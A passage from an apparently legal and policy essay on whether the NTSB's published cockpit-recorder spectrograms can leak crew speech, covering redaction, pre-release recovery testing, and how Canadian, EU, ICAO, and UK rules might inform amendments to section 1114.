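For the UPS recording, a combination would have worked better than any one of these. The NTSB could have published a spectrogram of the frequencies above 5 kHz, an average spectrum covering the full range, and a short table of the 2.1 kHz tone's strength in each second. Outsiders could then have followed the higher tone in detail, checked both frequencies, and looked for a peak near 4.2 kHz, without hearing what the crew said.

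Whichever method they choose, staff must remove the unwanted data from the file itself, because a PDF can still contain the parts of an image hidden by a white box or cropping.

### Trying to recover the speech before release

Someone at the NTSB should then try to recover audio from the finished document, as an outsider would. The tester would extract every image at its stored resolution, run Griffin-Lim and try the learned models available at the time. A colleague who had not read the transcript would listen to the results and write down any words they heard. Even a much more careful attempt than McElhone's would take far less time than transcribing a recording.

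Such a test can catch mistakes that a general rule would miss, such as a full-size image left in an appendix. It cannot prove that an image will always be safe, because a docket stays online for years and methods for recovering speech improve. The agency could allow for this by testing a more detailed version than the one it plans to publish. If nobody can recover words from an image with twice as many columns, the published version has some margin of safety.

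Testing old dockets is also worthwhile, but it comes late. MiGFlug's *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026), an article on an aviation site, argues that every spectrogram the NTSB has ever published is still online somewhere. That is probably an exaggeration, since few people would have wanted copies of most of them, but the agency cannot retrieve the copies that people did make. The article also predicts fewer raw spectrograms and more heavily redacted images, and calls this "a real loss for openness".

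### What the public would lose

Losing the images matters because identifying a sound takes judgement. A reader who knows only that the Atlas Air click sounded similar to a switch cannot tell how close the match was. An independent engineer who has the images can assess it.

The NTSB could avoid some of this loss by generating an artificial tone with the same frequencies and changes in strength, and asking whether anyone recognised it. A mechanic who has worked on MD-11s for 20 years might know the ringing by ear but get nothing from a graph. The tone would contain no sound from the crew. The agency could also publish detailed spectrograms of its tests on the other MD-11, as long as nobody was talking during them. If it recorded those tests with a CVR, it would first have to decide whether the recordings fall under the ban, which applies to those "related to" an accident.

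For the accident recording, the NTSB could let a few independent acoustics specialists examine the full spectrogram under the nondisclosure agreement that CVR group members already sign. The specialists could then publish their opinion of the agency's analysis without publishing the image. This would be a weaker check than making the spectrogram public, since the NTSB would choose the specialists. But an independent university laboratory would have no stake in the result, unlike the organisations that most outside members of a CVR group come from.

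Closing whole dockets withholds much more information from the public than lowering the resolution of a few spectrograms would. People who wanted maintenance records or wreckage photographs from one of the 41 investigations had to wait because of a problem with spectrograms. If the NTSB keeps a list of the sound studies in its archive, it can withdraw only those files the next time somebody finds a better way to turn spectrograms back into audio.

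### Adding images of sound to the law

Carefully prepared spectrograms would reduce the harm to the crew and their families, but it would remain unclear whether the law allows their release. If "any part" of a recording includes the sound of a bell, it may also include an image of the ringing above 5 kHz, even if the image contains no speech. Congress would need to ban images that reveal the crew's voices and clearly permit the others.

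Canada defines a recording more broadly than section 1114(c) does. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act* (2022) defines an on-board recording as "the whole or any part of" a recording of voice communications or a video of the crew, and the term "includes a transcript or substantial summary of such a recording". There is a good argument that this definition covers a detailed spectrogram, which preserves far more of a conversation than a summary does. The argument is not conclusive, because legislators were probably thinking of summaries in words.

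The European Union takes another approach. Article 14 of Regulation 996/2010 lists records that "shall not be made available or used for purposes other than safety investigation". The list includes "cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts", which leaves the same doubt about spectrograms as the American ban. But it also includes "material subsequently produced during the course of the investigation". The examples given are notes, drafts and opinions, but an image that an investigator computes from a recording arguably fits the general wording.

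Even so, the European rule might not have kept the UPS image private. Article 16 allows a report to include protected information "only when relevant to the analysis", and a spectrogram of an unexplained sound may well be relevant. The article does not require investigators to check whether someone could reconstruct voices from the image.

The international standard leaves more to each country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for Annex 13, revised its rules on protecting investigation records in 2016. The *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) gives guidance on these rules, with a separate section on keeping audio and image recordings from the public. An older edition of *Annex 13* restricted publication mainly by relevance: "Parts of the records not relevant to the analysis shall not be disclosed." That wording has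 the same weakness as the European article, because an image can be relevant and still contain a voice.

According to IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023), paragraph 5.12 of the annex protects "cockpit voice recordings, airborne image recordings and any transcripts from such recordings". Paragraph 5.12.1 recommends that countries decide whether other records, including those an investigating agency generates, "need to be protected in the same way". The United States could therefore protect spectrograms without a change to the annex, but the annex does not require it to.

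Two and a half years before the UPS release, the pilots' federation IFALPA complained that ICAO had never defined a cockpit voice recording, and proposed a definition that would cover one made "by any device". IFALPA wanted to close gaps in the rules, but it was worried about phones and portable cameras, the issue in the Wolk case, and overlooked new ways of using existing recordings. Its definition would do little about spectrograms, because an engineer makes one from a recording, not directly from cockpit sound.

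Congress would do better to borrow these definitions than their accompanying publication rules. Section 28 of the Canadian act treats transcripts as privileged and does not require publication of the relevant parts. The European regulation requires a final report, within 12 months if possible, but no public file of evidence like the NTSB's docket. Either system would deny American readers far more information than a rule against detailed spectrograms would.

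The Canadian act is more flexible in one respect. It lets Canada's Transportation Safety Board make any use of a recording that it "considers necessary in the interests of transportation safety", though the board may not knowingly release portions unrelated to the causes of an accident or to safety problems. The board could arguably play a few seconds of an unexplained ringing to the public and ask for help, which the NTSB may not do even when it needs the help.

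Congress could protect any image or data from which someone could reproduce the sound of a crew member's voice. This would be better than protecting "anything from which speech can be recovered". That phrase could cover a transcript, because a computer can read one aloud, and it might miss a scream. Congress could limit the test to methods reasonably available when the NTSB published an image, although the agency should have the power to withdraw old images as methods improve.

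The same amendment should require the NTSB to publish a safer version whenever a relevant image fails the test. Otherwise staff could avoid all risk by withholding every sound study. The NTSB would still judge its own work, and a requester could challenge its decision under FOIA only if a judge was willing to hear expert evidence about what an algorithm can recover from the image.

### Extending the rule on still images

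A smaller amendment would build on Congress's compromise on video. In the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the privacy rule in subsection (g) covers only "any still image obtained from a video recorder". Congress could extend it to images made from a voice recorder, but it would also have to add them to paragraph (2) of section 1114(c), because subsection (g) only sets conditions for publishing images that paragraph (2) already allows.

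That change would favour the public, because the NTSB would have to publish relevant spectrograms in some form, even when they were troublesome to prepare. It would also give the agency clear permission to publish the part of the image above 5 kHz.

The existing privacy test is a poor fit for sound, however. It protects information that "readily identifies" someone, so a coarse spectrogram might not be protected even if it revealed much of what the crew said. A detailed one might not be protected either if the NTSB argued that nobody can identify a pilot by looking at coloured bands. Congress would need to add the sound of a person's voice to what subsection (g) protects, whether or not a listener could identify the speaker.

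Subsection (d), which covers recorders in trains and other surface vehicles, has the same gap. If Congress amended only the aviation rule, the NTSB could face the same question over a spectrogram from a locomotive cab or a ship's bridge.

### Restricting republication

A ban on sharing reconstructed audio would deal directly with the clips on X and Reddit. Canada's act comes closest, because it says "no person" may "knowingly communicate an on-board recording", a ban that is not limited to investigators. It may not cover reconstructed audio, because the act defines a recording as one made by equipment on the flight deck, and the clips were made on a home computer. But a prosecutor could argue that the clips reproduce part of the original.

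The UK Government's *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) makes it illegal for inspectors, other officials, and anyone to whom they have made a protected record available to knowingly breach the European restrictions. A court would probably limit that last group to people who receive a record in confidence, although a literal reading might include everyone who downloads a file that inspectors have posted online. The word "knowingly" would also excuse an official who did not know that a voice could be recovered from a picture, which is the explanation the NTSB's spokesperson gave.

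Congress could adopt the British rule for officials and investigation participants fairly easily, adding a legal penalty for breaching duties that are now enforced mainly through agency discipline and nondisclosure agreements. A Canadian-style ban on everyone would raise First Amendment problems, especially where the NTSB had published the source material. It would also be hard to enforce against people outside the United States, who could download the same PDF and run the same program. Changing the image before release protects the crew from anyone who downloads it, but it also removes some detail that honest analysts might have used.
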